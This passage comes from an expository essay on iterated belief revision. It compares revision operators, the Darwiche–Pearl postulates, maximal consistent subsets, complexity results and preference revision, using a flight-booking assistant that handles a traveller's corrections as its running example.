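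Recalcitrance, proposed by Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas, is stronger still. If c and e are consistent with each other, an agent that revises by c and then by e must still accept c, whatever it believed before. After revision by c, every option that satisfies c must therefore rank above every option that violates it. DP1 and DP2 already fix the order within the two groups, so lexicographic revision is the only admissible operator that satisfies recalcitrance.

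An example from Booth and Chandler suggests that recalcitrance is too strong. We learn that a woman is a professional archer, and then that she missed the target at five yards. Both statements could be true, but it is reasonable to conclude that she is not a professional. A request can undermine an earlier one in the same way. A traveller who asks to stay within budget and then asks for a bed has not contradicted herself, since a fare within budget might include one, but she has probably decided to spend more.

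### Which operators meet which conditions

The next table tests the ordering forms, because refinement does not guarantee success and the match between the two forms depends on it.

| Operator | Success | DP1 | DP2 | DP3 | DP4 | Independence | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Restrained | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
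| Natural | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Refinement | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Very radical | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Full meet | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The flights supply a case for each failure.

| Operator and failure | Before | Correction | After | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained: recalcitrance | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | d | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ | bd̄ stays above b̄d |
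| Natural: Independence, recalcitrance | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | d | bd > bd̄ > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | b̄d stays tied with b̄d̄ |
| Refinement: success | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ | ¬(b∧d) | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ | bd stays on top |
| Refinement: recalcitrance | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | d | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ | bd̄ stays above b̄d |
| Very radical: DP2 | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | d | bd > b̄d > {bd̄, b̄d̄} | bd̄ loses its lead over b̄d̄ |
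| Full meet: DP2, Independence, recalcitrance | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | d | bd > {bd̄, b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd̄ loses its lead over b̄d̄, and b̄d gains none |
| Full meet: DP1 | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ | ¬(b∧d) | bd̄ > {bd, b̄d, b̄d̄} | b̄d loses its lead over b̄d̄ |
| Full meet: DP3 | bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄ | b | bd > {bd̄, b̄d, b̄d̄} | bd̄ loses its lead over b̄d |

Very radical revision violates DP2, which would soon annoy a customer. If a traveller asks for a cheap flight, then a direct one, and then says she would like a stop after all, the assistant is indifferent between cheap and expensive flights with a stop, even though she never withdrew her request to stay within budget. The assistant lost that request when she asked for a direct flight, because it merged all the flights with a stop into one class.

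An agent that starts from a flat ordering and uses only full meet revision can violate only DP2 among the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, even though full meet looks worst in the table. The agent's orderings have at most two classes, and the DP1 and DP3 failures need at least three. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, report a similar result for several agents with beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs. Their generalised full meet operator satisfies all their generalised AGM postulates and all but one of their generalised postulates for iteration.

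### The red bird and the limits of Independence

Natural revision satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, although Darwiche and Pearl argued against it. In their red bird example, natural revision discards the belief about the animal's colour once the animal turns out not to be a bird. In the flight version, the corrections are b (within budget), then d (direct), then ¬b. After the first two, natural revision ranks the flights bd > bd̄ > {b̄d, b̄d̄}, so when the traveller gives up on her budget, the assistant is indifferent between the expensive direct flight and the expensive one with a stop.

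Independence prevents this. If she had said only ¬b after her first request, direct flights would not have been ruled out, so an assistant that has also heard d must choose a direct flight. Restrained and lexicographic revision both give this result. One reason Booth and Meyer give for accepting Independence is that it follows the spirit of Darwiche and Pearl's argument and eliminates the operator they criticised.

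Liberatore's hunter example is a counterexample to Independence as a universal rule. The hunter gets the same three inputs but is right to forget the colour, because he believed it only as part of a story about a bird. A traveller's request can depend on an earlier one in the same way. She might ask for a direct flight only because budget airlines have lost her luggage at connections. If her employer then offers to pay for a better airline, she no longer has a reason to avoid a stop, so natural revision is right to rank direct and connecting flights equally.

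These two travellers send identical messages to assistants with identical orderings, so no postulate about formulas and orderings can give the right result for both. A defender of Independence can reply that the second traveller's request was not really d. She meant "if it is within budget, it should be direct", which is b→d. Lexicographic revision by b, then b→d, then ¬b gives

{b̄d, b̄d̄} > bd > bd̄

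and this tie between the two expensive flights is what she wants. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the postulate, but it hands a hard problem to whatever turns her words into formulas.

### "Cheap and direct" in one message

DP2 raises a similar problem about how to encode a request. It works well when someone changes her mind and then changes it back. Suppose lexicographic revision by b and then d has produced bd > b̄d > bd̄ > b̄d̄. The traveller says she would like a stop, then says she wants to go direct after all. Revising by ¬d and then by d restores the original ordering. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* calls DP2 controversial but connects the intuition behind it to the recovery axiom, which says that an agent who gives up a belief and then regains it should also regain any other beliefs lost with it.

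The trouble starts when one message contains two wishes. Suppose all four flights are tied and the traveller asks for a flight that is "cheap and direct", which the assistant records as b∧d. Lexicographic, natural and restrained revision all produce

bd > {bd̄, b̄d, b̄d̄}

She then says she is willing to go over budget, and the assistant records ¬b. This contradicts b∧d, so by DP2 the assistant must respond as if she had never sent the first message. It therefore loses her preference for a direct flight and ranks the two expensive flights equally. If she had sent b and d as separate messages, both restrained and lexicographic revision would now choose the expensive direct flight.

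One explanation is that the assistant erred by combining her wishes into a single formula. A revision operator treats b∧d as the set of options that satisfy it, which is {bd}. The formula b∧(b↔d), "within budget, and direct if and only if within budget", describes the same set. If the assistant kept the unaffected half of b∧d after ¬b, it would keep d and offer a direct flight, but with b∧(b↔d) it would keep b↔d and insist on a stop. Extensionality requires it to treat equivalent formulas alike, and the set {bd} gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing it over the other.

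The opposing view is that the vocabulary itself shows how to divide the set. Budget and directness are separate attributes, so a flight that has one of them should rank above a flight that has neither:

bd > {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄

An assistant with this ordering would respond to ¬b by offering the expensive direct flight. But under DP2, revising a flat ordering by b∧d cannot produce that ordering, because bd̄, b̄d and b̄d̄ all violate b∧d and must stay tied.

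Rohit Parikh's relevance axiom supports the opposing view. Roughly, if an agent's beliefs divide into parts that share no vocabulary, new information about one part should not change the others. If the assistant learns b∧d and then ¬b, the axiom requires it to keep d, whereas DP2 and vacuity together require it to leave d open, and no operator can do both. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) proved in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates are, in a strong sense, inconsistent with Parikh's axiom.

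For the booking assistant, it is easier to fix how requests are packaged. The assistant can split "cheap and direct" into b and d before revising, and leave a request whole if the traveller wants both attributes or neither. But it has to put the split parts in some order. If the next correction is ¬(b∧d), lexicographic revision gives up whichever part came first, although the traveller expressed no priority between them. Parallel revision avoids this arbitrary order by taking in several formulas at once, but there is little work on repeating it. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* identifies only two earlier discussions of iterated parallel revision, by Zhang in 2004 and by Delgrande and Jin in 2012.

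### Why DP2 clashed with AGM

When Darwiche and Pearl first proposed their postulates in 1994, DP2 had a more basic problem. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, proved that no revision operator on belief sets can satisfy both DP2 and the basic AGM postulates. Their proof uses a contradiction, ⊥, followed by a tautology, ⊤:

1. ⊤ entails ¬⊥, so by DP2, K∗⊥∗⊤ = K∗⊤ for every belief set K.
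2. By success and closure, K∗⊥ contains every formula, whatever K was. The left side is therefore the same for every K.
3. By inclusion and vacuity, K∗⊤ = K whenever K is consistent, since a tautology adds nothing.
4. All consistent belief sets would therefore have to be equal, which is absurd.

DP2 clashes with the assumption that revision depends only on the belief set and the input, even if contradictory inputs are excluded, as they are in Booth and Meyer's framework. Suppose one traveller has asked for a direct flight, so her best flights are bd and b̄d. Another has asked only that a flight within budget be direct, so her best flights are bd, b̄d and b̄d̄. Both then ask to stay within budget, which leaves bd as the best flight for each. Next, both say ¬b. By DP2, each should get what ¬b alone would have given her, which is b̄d for the first traveller and a tie between b̄d and b̄d̄ for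 the second. But their belief sets were identical when they said ¬b, so if revision depends only on the belief set and the input, both must get the same result.

Freund and Lehmann kept belief sets and gave up the full version of DP2. They proposed that when an input contradicts the agent's beliefs, the result should depend on the input alone. This condition is consistent with AGM, and the two together imply DP1, DP3, DP4 and a restricted version of DP2. The agent has fixed default assumptions, and when an input contradicts its beliefs, it discards those beliefs and adopts the input along with whatever normally follows from it. They compare this to a physicist who revises a theory after an experiment without revising the scientific method. An assistant built this way would respond to ¬b with its standard over-budget proposal for both travellers. Freund and Lehmann acknowledge that the condition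 may seem unattractive at first, and they suggest that the AGM framework may not be right for studying iterated revision.

They also distinguish two views of repeated revision. On the static view, the agent uses one fixed method to revise any belief set. On the dynamic view, each input changes both the agent's beliefs and its method for revising them next time. Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version takes the dynamic view. Their operators revise an epistemic state, which includes the belief set and everything else that guides later revisions. Two agents with the same belief set must respond alike to the same input only if their epistemic states are also identical. Booth and Meyer trace this weakening of AGM to Freund and Lehmann's criticism.

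With orderings as states, the two travellers no longer cause a problem. After both have asked to stay within budget, lexicographic revision stores

bd > bd̄ > b̄d > b̄d̄

for the first and

bd > bd̄ > {b̄d, b̄d̄}

for the second. Both assistants propose the cheap direct flight, but when they hear ¬b, each responds as DP2 requires.

### Is an ordering enough?

If belief sets leave out too much, orderings might too. Lexicographic, natural and restrained revision each compute the new ordering from only the old one and the input, which assumes that the old ordering contains enough information. Booth and Chandler use a story about a party to argue against this assumption in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*.

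Someone believes that neither Sam nor Pam will attend, because the venue is far out of town. If she learned that one of them was going, she would still expect the other to stay at home. If she learned only that at least one was going, she would have no idea which. These facts determine how she ranks the four possibilities:

neither goes > {only Pam, only Sam} > both go

She then learns that Pam is going, and after that, that Sam is going. If she thinks the two have never met, the news about Sam gives her no reason to doubt the news about Pam, and she should conclude that both are going. But if she firmly believes that they dislike each other and avoid going to the same parties, she may reasonably conclude that Pam has changed her plans. The ranking is the same in both versions, so each operator gives the same result in both and can match the reasonable conclusion in only one. She ends up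 believing that both are going under lexicographic revision, and that only Sam is going under natural or restrained revision.

Booth and Chandler trace the problem to the ranking, which does not record whether she regards the news about Sam as evidence against the news about Pam. Similarly, a booking assistant has to distinguish a new request that replaces the old one from a new request that adds to it.

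Their second pair of cases is less convincing. Here she believes that the host has cancelled the party, so learning that Pam is going leaves it open whether Sam is going too. Booth and Chandler hold that if she is unsure how well the two are getting on, she may suspend judgement about Pam once she hears that Sam is going. But the news about Sam is compatible with everything she believes by then, so by vacuity she must keep her belief about Pam. Like the Verdi case, this example challenges AGM itself, whether or not the agent's state is an ordering.

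Another objection to the first pair is that the two versions differ in what she believes about Sam and Pam's relationship, so an ordering whose vocabulary included that relationship could distinguish them. Booth and Chandler respond by imagining an agent whose vocabulary covers only whether Pam goes and whether Sam goes. This agent could still treat the two facts as related or as unrelated, and neither attitude seems irrational. They find it unappealing to use orderings only for agents with richer vocabularies and represent other agents by something else. The booking assistant, whose vocabulary contains only b and d, resembles their imagined agent.

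One way to enrich the state, from Booth, Meyer and Wong's *A Bad Day Surfing is Better than a Good Day Working*, is to give each option two positions, one for a good day and one for a bad day. The agent ranks all these positions together, so someone who loves surfing might rank a bad day at the beach above a good day at the office. After a correction, every option that satisfies it takes its good-day position, every option that violates it takes its bad-day position, and the options are reordered by those positions.

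Suppose the assistant's ordering is bd > {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄ and the traveller says ¬(b∧d). This gives the cheap direct flight (bd) a bad day and the others a good one. In the table, lower numbers are better, and each row is a different state with the same initial ordering.

| Good-day positions (bd; bd̄ and b̄d; b̄d̄) | Bad-day positions (same order) | Ordering after ¬(b∧d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | bd > {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄ |
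| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | {bd̄, b̄d} > {bd, b̄d̄} |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄ > bd |

The top row behaves like refinement and the bottom row like lexicographic revision. The middle row, which uses numbers from one of Booth and colleagues' examples, falls between the two. The extra positions record how much a single correction can change the ranking, information that the ordering alone lacks. They do not guarantee success, as the top row shows.

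A correction must also change the richer state. The current positions determine the new ordering, but not the new positions needed for the next revision. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *How to Revise a Total Preorder*, acknowledge that the problem of iteration therefore recurs, now for the positions instead of the ordering. They propose several properties that a rule for revising the positions should have, and construct an operator that satisfies them all.

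## How do maximal consistent subsets decide which corrections survive?

A revision operator processes each correction as it arrives and stores only the resulting ordering. An assistant could instead keep the list of corrections and decide which to honour each time it proposes a flight. No flight satisfies all of b, d and ¬(b∧d), so the assistant must set at least one correction aside, but it should set aside no more than necessary.

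A set of corrections is a maximal consistent subset, or maxcons, if some option satisfies all of them and no option satisfies all of them plus another correction from the stream. (If the corrections compare pairs of options, a set is consistent when a single ordering can satisfy all of them, so a set containing a cycle is inconsistent.) To find the maxcons of the flight example, one can list the corrections that each flight satisfies and cross out every list contained in a longer one. The expensive flight with a stop, b̄d̄, satisfies only ¬(b∧d). The lists for bd̄ and b̄d each contain that correction and another one, so the list for b̄d̄ is crossed out and the other three remain.

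| Maxcons | Correction set aside | Flight | Operators that rank this flight first |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b, d} | ¬(b∧d) | bd | refinement |
| {b, ¬(b∧d)} | d | bd̄ | natural, restrained |
| {d, ¬(b∧d)} | b | b̄d | lexicographic, very radical |

Refinement, restrained revision and lexicographic revision each pick a different maxcons. When the initial ordering is flat, all three must pick one because they satisfy DP1, DP2 and Independence in their ordering forms. Suppose flight u satisfies every correction that flight v satisfies and at least one more. The two start out tied. DP1 and DP2 keep their order whenever both satisfy a correction or both violate it, and Independence puts u strictly ahead once a correction is satisfied by u alone. Since v never satisfies a correction that u violates, v ends up below u and cannot be among the best. The corrections that a best option satisfies therefore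 form a maxcons.

Natural revision violates Independence and has no such guarantee. After b, d and ¬b it honours only ¬b, although d and ¬b are consistent.

### Accepting what all the subsets share

If nothing favours one maxcons over another, a cautious assistant can accept only what follows from all of them. None of the traveller's corrections does, because each is missing from one maxcons and false of the flight that maxcons describes. The three flights have only "b or d" in common, so the assistant learns just that it should avoid the expensive flight with a stop.

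This conclusion is safe and does not depend on the order in which she spoke. But it still allows bd, the flight she has just turned down. The assistant could restore success by considering only the maxcons that contain her latest correction. It could then conclude that she should get exactly one of the two attributes, but not which one.

Choosing a single maxcons settles that question, but it commits the assistant to a choice that the corrections alone may not justify. Listing all the maxcons first is seldom practical. If a traveller has said both yes and no to each of ten attributes at different times, her corrections have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maxcons. The assistant therefore needs a way to construct the chosen maxcons directly.

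### Working back from the newest correction

One way is to give newer corrections priority over older ones:

1. Keep the newest correction.
2. Go to the next older one. If some option satisfies it together with everything kept so far, keep it. Otherwise skip it.
3. Repeat step 2 until the oldest correction.

In the flight example, the assistant keeps ¬(b∧d), which leaves bd̄, b̄d and b̄d̄. It can then add d, which leaves only b̄d, and because b̄d is over budget, it cannot also add b. It therefore keeps {d, ¬(b∧d)} and proposes the expensive direct flight.

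The procedure is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a decision. It does not need to, because the assistant never drops anything it has kept, so a correction skipped for conflicting with the kept set also conflicts with the final set. The final set is therefore always a maxcons.

Because the greedy procedure skips a conflicting correction and carries on, it can keep older corrections that other procedures lose. Suppose the traveller had first asked for wifi, w, so that the stream is w, b, d, ¬(b∧d). The greedy procedure skips b but still keeps w. Liberatore shows that very radical revision from a flat start gives the same result as a similar procedure that stops at the first conflict. That procedure keeps ¬(b∧d) and d, then stops at b and never reaches w, so the traveller loses her request for wifi because of a dispute about price. Full meet revision works forwards from the oldest correction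 and starts afresh at every conflict. It accumulates w, b and d, then discards all three when ¬(b∧d) arrives.

### Why this matches lexicographic revision

The greedy procedure finds exactly the best options after a stream of lexicographic revisions, each of which moves the options that satisfy the correction above those that do not. Liberatore calls this a folklore theorem and includes a proof for completeness. Let L₁, …, Lₙ be the corrections from oldest to newest, let ≤ be the ordering that lexicographic revision produces from them, starting from a flat ordering, and let P be any formula that some option satisfies. Then

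best([P], ≤) = [keep(P, Lₙ, …, L₁)]

where keep(P, Lₙ, …, L₁) is the conjunction of everything the procedure retains if it starts from P and works back from Lₙ to L₁. If P is true of every option, the left side is simply the set of best options.

The proof is by induction on the number of corrections, but each step adds a correction before the oldest one instead of after the newest.

1. With no corrections, all options are tied, so the best options that satisfy P are all the options that satisfy P. The procedure retains only P, so the two sides agree.
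2. Assume the theorem holds for the stream L₂, …, Lₙ, and insert an older correction L₁ before it.
3. A lexicographic revision at the very start of a stream has the same effect as a refinement at the very end. Inserting L₁ therefore splits some classes of the finished ordering and moves no option past one that was strictly better.
4. The options that were best among those satisfying P all belong to one class. If some of them satisfy L₁, these are now the best. If none do, the best options are the same as before.
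5. The last step of the procedure does the same thing. It adds L₁ if some of the remaining options satisfy it and otherwise leaves the set as it was.

On the flight example, the induction starts with the traveller's last correction alone, then inserts d before it, then b before that:

{bd̄, b̄d, b̄d̄} > bd

b̄d > {bd̄, b̄d̄} > bd

b̄d > bd̄ > b̄d̄ > bd

Correction b comes too late to affect the top class, which has only one flight left, but it still separates the two flights that have a stop.

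The theorem also covers options other than the best ones. If P picks out only two options, the procedure works back through the corrections until it reaches one on which the two differ, and that correction determines which ranks higher. The list of corrections therefore determines the whole ordering, and the assistant can recover any part of it when needed.

### When some flights are unavailable

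P can also describe which flights are available. Suppose the expensive direct flight is full, so every available direct flight is within budget. The assistant starts from P = d→b, which leaves bd, bd̄ and b̄d̄. It adds ¬(b∧d), which rules out bd, skips d because no direct flight remains, and adds b. This leaves bd̄, the cheap flight with a stop, which is second in the full ordering.

The assistant could have reached the same proposal by treating d→b as a fourth correction, but that would have been a mistake. Lexicographic revision by d→b yields

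bd̄ > b̄d̄ > bd > b̄d

and if a seat on the expensive direct flight became free, the assistant would now regard that flight as the worst of the four. A constraint narrows the choice for as long as it holds and leaves the ordering alone.

Under this rule, no number of older corrections can outweigh a newer one. Suppose only bd and b̄d̄ have seats, so P is b↔d. The assistant first adds the newest correction, ¬(b∧d), which leaves only b̄d̄, so it has to skip both d and b. It proposes the expensive flight with a stop, which satisfies one of the traveller's corrections, over the cheap direct flight, which satisfies two. To get the same result, a numerical scheme would have to give each correction more weight than all earlier ones combined.

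### Priorities other than recency

The priority order need not be the order of arrival. Bernhard Nebel's prioritised base revision of 1992, which builds on work by David Poole and Gerhard Brewka, sorts formulas into ranks. The agent takes as much as it consistently can from the top rank, then adds as much as it can from the next, and so on. If every rank contains a single formula and newer formulas rank higher, this is the greedy procedure. Liberatore notes that Nebel's method can encode iterated lexicographic revision by placing each formula in a class of its own.

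When a user asks for a flight that is "cheap and direct", the assistant can split the message into b and d and place both in one rank, which avoids inventing a priority between them. If ¬(b∧d) then arrives in a higher rank, the assistant can add either b or d but not both. This leaves two candidate sets, and the assistant has no reason to prefer the cheap flight with a stop to the expensive direct one.

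The drawback is that the result may no longer be a total preorder, the kind of ordering used so far. Suppose a traveller asks for b (within budget), d (direct) and w (wifi) in one message, and three flights have seats. One meets only b, one meets only d, and one meets both b and w. The cheap flight with wifi beats the plain cheap one, but neither ranks above or below the direct one. The best flights are therefore the direct one and the cheap one with wifi. If the flight with wifi then sells out, the plain cheap flight joins the direct one at the top. This couldn't happen in a total preorder, where the direct flight would rank strictly above the plain cheap one because only the direct flight was among the best before. The change violates subexpansion, one of the AGM postulates, but it is reasonable for an assistant that doesn't know whether budget or directness matters more.

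*Belief revision by examples* (2014) examines how much freedom the choice of ranks gives. Merging formulas by priority means taking the disjunction of the maxcons that rank best. For the traveller's three corrections, each of the seven possible combinations of maxcons results from some ranking, but for other sets of formulas, some combinations result from none. Suppose the four requests are b, ¬b, d and ¬d, and the assistant wants to conclude "both attributes or neither". Any ranking that leaves both b and ¬b possible must place them in the same rank, and likewise for d and ¬d, but then all four flights remain, including the two with only one attribute.

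In *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006) argue that in a static world, an observation does not deserve more trust because it arrived later. Standard accounts give later observations priority, even though they assume that the world does not change while the agent observes it. Delgrande and colleagues suggest that the agent instead merge all the observations with its beliefs and rank them by reliability. They also propose postulates for such merging and use them to examine existing merging operators.

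Under this proposal, the traveller's flight depends on how the assistant ranks her corrections based on her messages. Any two of her corrections are compatible, so the greedy procedure always keeps the two with the highest priority and skips the third. If she has said that her budget is firm and that she never wants another 4 a.m. departure, d has the lowest priority and she gets the cheap flight with a stop, whatever order she said these things in.

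An assistant can also give some corrections priority over others by mixing operators. If it treats some corrections as lexicographic revisions and others as refinements, Liberatore's algorithm goes through the lexicographic revisions from newest to oldest, then through the refinements from oldest to newest. Suppose the assistant takes the request for a direct flight as a mild suggestion and records it as a refinement. The algorithm keeps ¬(b∧d), adds b on the way back, and cannot add d on the way forward, so the older request overrides the newer one because the assistant classed the newer one as a suggestion.

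The question of priority becomes sharper when two people correct the same assistant. Zhang and Zhang (2008), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, describe a couple planning next year's budget. The husband wants a new car and, less urgently, a holiday at home. The wife wants a holiday overseas, then a new kitchen, then to avoid a loan. They can take only one holiday, and a car plus an overseas holiday would require a loan. If the greedy procedure goes through the husband's list first, he gets both his wishes and she loses the trip she wanted most. If it starts with her list, she gets all three of hers and he gets nothing. Zhang and Zhang extend Nebel's method to two parties who rank their demands separately and each try to get their highest-ranked demands into a consistent agreement.

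### What the computation costs

With n corrections, the procedure makes at most n consistency checks, and the assistant needs one more to determine whether every best option satisfies a further formula Q. Each check can be hard, because the assistant has to find out whether any combination of attributes satisfies a formula. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A satisfying combination is easy to verify, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

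Deciding whether every best option satisfies Q is in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for an NP problem. Liberatore proves that this decision problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class, even if the stream contains only lexicographic revisions or only refinements. The problem is no easier with natural or restrained revision.

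The hardness proof starts from a problem known to be complete for Δ₂ᵖ. Given a formula F and attributes x₁, …, xₙ, the problem is to decide whether xₙ ends up true when each attribute in turn is made true if F and the earlier choices allow it. Lexicographic revision by xₙ, …, x₁ and finally F solves this problem, because the greedy procedure starts from F and then tries x₁, …, xₙ in order. The flight example is a small instance with d as x₁, b as x₂ and ¬(b∧d) as F, and b ends up false.

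The difficulty arises because each check depends on earlier answers. The assistant cannot check whether b is compatible with what it has kept until it knows whether it kept d. Full meet revision and very radical revision, the operators that discard the most, are the easiest to compute because the assistant can run all their checks at once. For full meet revision, it tests every unbroken run of corrections, which takes n(n+1)/2 checks (six for the traveller), and reads the result from the answers. Both problems are complete for Δ₂ᵖ[log n], a class that complexity theorists believe to be smaller than Δ₂ᵖ.

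Committing to one maxcons also takes less computation than the cautious reading, which must consider all of them. Liberatore reports that Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved most syntax-based methods of single revision complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains Δ₂ᵖ and is probably larger.

These are worst-case results, and modern satisfiability solvers handle many large formulas. Some restricted languages also remove the difficulty, such as Horn formulas, which are conjunctions of clauses that each have at most one attribute that is not negated. All three of the traveller's corrections are Horn formulas, since ¬(b∧d) is equivalent to "not b or not d". If every correction is a Horn formula, so is everything the procedure keeps, and each check takes polynomial time.

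Writing out the whole ordering can take exponentially more space than listing the corrections that produce it. Lexicographic revision can double the number of classes with every correction, because it can split every class. Liberatore proves that n corrections, each about a separate attribute, produce 2ⁿ classes with one option in each. For twenty such corrections, a list with one formula per class would need more than a million formulas. Natural revision adds at most one class at a time, so m natural revisions produce at most m+1 classes, and a short stream of them cannot encode the same ordering. The list of twenty lexicographic corrections does encode it, and the greedy procedure's answer is also short because it is a conjunction of some of those corrections.

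### Deleting old corrections

The list itself grows with every correction, so an assistant that serves the same traveller for years will want to shorten it. A tempting rule is to delete whatever the greedy procedure skips. In the flight example this would delete b, and it would be wrong. Without b, the ordering is

b̄d > {bd̄, b̄d̄} > bd

and if the expensive direct flight is full, the assistant no longer knows that the traveller would prefer the cheaper of the two flights with a stop. A correction that loses at the top of the ordering can still do its work further down.

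Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, gives the exact condition for deleting the oldest correction without changing the ordering. Consider every way of making each later correction true or false. The oldest correction is redundant if and only if each of these combinations implies either the correction or its negation. The reason is that the oldest correction can only break ties, and two options remain tied after the later corrections exactly when they agree on all of them. For the traveller, the later corrections are d and ¬(b∧d):

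- If both are true, the only flight is b̄d.
- If only d is true, the only flight is bd.
- If only ¬(b∧d) is true, the flights are bd̄ and b̄d̄.
- No flight makes both false.

In the third case b is true of one flight and false of the other, so the assistant has to keep it.

A correction b becomes redundant if the traveller later repeats it or asks for its opposite, ¬b, which separates the same flights. With only two corrections, the older one is redundant exactly when it is impossible to satisfy, impossible to violate, equivalent to the newer one, or equivalent to the newer one's negation. In longer streams, a correction can become redundant even if she never repeats or reverses it. Suppose she asks for b, then d, then "both or neither", b↔d. The last two corrections already give every flight its own place, so b is redundant.

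Testing for redundancy is coNP-complete, even with two corrections. Here a "no" answer has a short proof, a pair of options that the oldest correction distinguishes and no later one does. A satisfiability solver can search for such a pair if the assistant gives it two copies of every attribute, one for each option. Horn formulas help less than they do with the greedy procedure. With two Horn corrections the test takes polynomial time, but with arbitrarily many it is coNP-complete again, and Liberatore leaves open where in between it becomes hard.

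Once the oldest correction is redundant, it stays redundant whatever the traveller says next, so the assistant never has to regret the deletion as long as every later correction stays on the list. It must delete the right copy, however. After b, d and b again, it can drop the first b but not the last, since d followed by b ranks the cheap flight with a stop above the expensive direct one, and b followed by d does the opposite. The condition also holds only for lexicographic revision. Under natural revision the same stream produces

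bd > bd̄ > {b̄d, b̄d̄}

but without the first b it produces

bd > b̄d > {bd̄, b̄d̄}

so the first b is not redundant, even though the traveller repeated it word for word.

Even under lexicographic revision, the guarantee covers only corrections the assistant may still receive, not ones it may have to take back. Suppose it deletes the first b and then discovers that the second came from another passenger. When it removes the second b as well, only d is left, and it has lost a budget that the traveller did ask it to respect.

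## What if each correction compares two options?

So far the traveller has described the flights she wants, but often a person only picks one of two options. The assistant shows the traveller two flights, x and y, and she picks x. She then picks y over a third flight, z, and finally picks z over x. Her corrections, in order, are x≻y, y≻z and z≻x, where ≻ means "is better than".

She could have given these answers without being careless. Suppose x is the cheapest flight, followed by y and then z; y is the fastest, followed by z and then x; and z leaves at the best time, followed by x and then y. If she always picks the flight that is better on two of these three counts, she will give these answers.

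The agent can test whether comparisons are consistent by drawing an arrow from the better option to the worse one in each. The comparisons conflict exactly when the arrows form a cycle. If there is no cycle, some option has no arrow pointing at it, so the agent can rank that option first, remove it and repeat. The traveller's three arrows form a cycle, but any two of them are consistent. Her corrections therefore have three maximal consistent (here, maximal acyclic) subsets, each containing two corrections.

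| Corrections kept | Correction set aside | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| x≻y and y≻z | z≻x | x≻y≻z |
| y≻z and z≻x | x≻y | y≻z≻x |
| z≻x and x≻y | y≻z | z≻x≻y |

The newest-first procedure keeps z≻x, adds y≻z and has to skip x≻y. It therefore selects y≻z≻x.

### Revising by distance

The newest-first procedure works on a list of corrections. Haret and Wallner instead start from a prior preference, which the agent revises when an authoritative source supplies new comparisons. These comparisons may omit some pairs and may contain a cycle. In their example, a streaming service ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy. The user then reports liking the comedy more than the arthouse film, so the service must decide where to put the biopic. The booking assistant faces the same decision about y if it holds x≻y≻z after two corrections and then receives z≻x.

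One of their two models, irresolute revision, chooses the rankings closest to the prior. A common measure of closeness is the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. Three rankings satisfy z≻x:

| Ranking | Pairs reversed from x≻y≻z | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| y≻z≻x | x and y, x and z | 2 |
| z≻x≻y | x and z, y and z | 2 |
| z≻y≻x | all three | 3 |

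The postulates for this model are the AGM postulates, applied to whole rankings instead of options. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem also holds, with a total preorder over rankings for each prior.

No set of comparisons describes exactly the two tied rankings, y≻z≻x and z≻x≻y. The only comparison they share is z≻x, which also holds in z≻y≻x. The agent began with a set of comparisons, but its result can't be expressed as one, so it cannot simply apply the operator again.

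Haret and Wallner prove that a large class of distances has this defect. The class contains every distance that is symmetric, does not depend on the options' names, ignores beginnings and endings that two rankings share, and agrees with Kendall tau whenever one ranking is closer than another under Kendall tau. Renaming x as z, y as x and z as y turns x≻y≻z into z≻x≻y, and y≻z≻x into x≻y≻z. The distance between the prior and y≻z≻x must therefore equal the distance between the prior and z≻x≻y, and both must be smaller than the distance to z≻y≻x, so the tie is unavoidable.

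A cruder distance, which treats all rankings other than the prior as equally far away, avoids this problem. It selects all three rankings that satisfy z≻x, and the single comparison z≻x describes that set. But the agent then forgets both earlier corrections. Haret and Wallner conjecture that the operator based on this distance is the only irresolute one whose result can always be described by a single set of comparisons.

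### Revising by the strength of comparisons

In their other model, resolute revision, the prior and the result are both complete rankings without ties, so the agent can revise again. The new information may still be partial. There are four postulates:

- The result contains the new information, and everything else in it comes from the prior or follows by transitivity from the two together.
- If the new information contains a cycle, the prior stays as it was.
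- Wording makes no difference.
- If the result of one revision is compatible with some further information, then revising by both pieces of information at once gives that same result.

The first postulate excludes z≻y≻x, because no selection of prior comparisons, combined with z≻x, gives both z≻y and y≻x. Together, the first two postulates also require the agent to keep any prior comparison that forms no cycle with the new information.

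Haret and Wallner's main theorem is that an operator satisfies the four postulates if and only if it works as follows. Each prior comes with a strict ranking of its adjacent comparisons, those between neighbours in the prior. The agent starts with the new information and every prior comparison that forms no cycle with it. It then goes through the adjacent comparisons, from most to least firmly held, and adds each one that creates no cycle.

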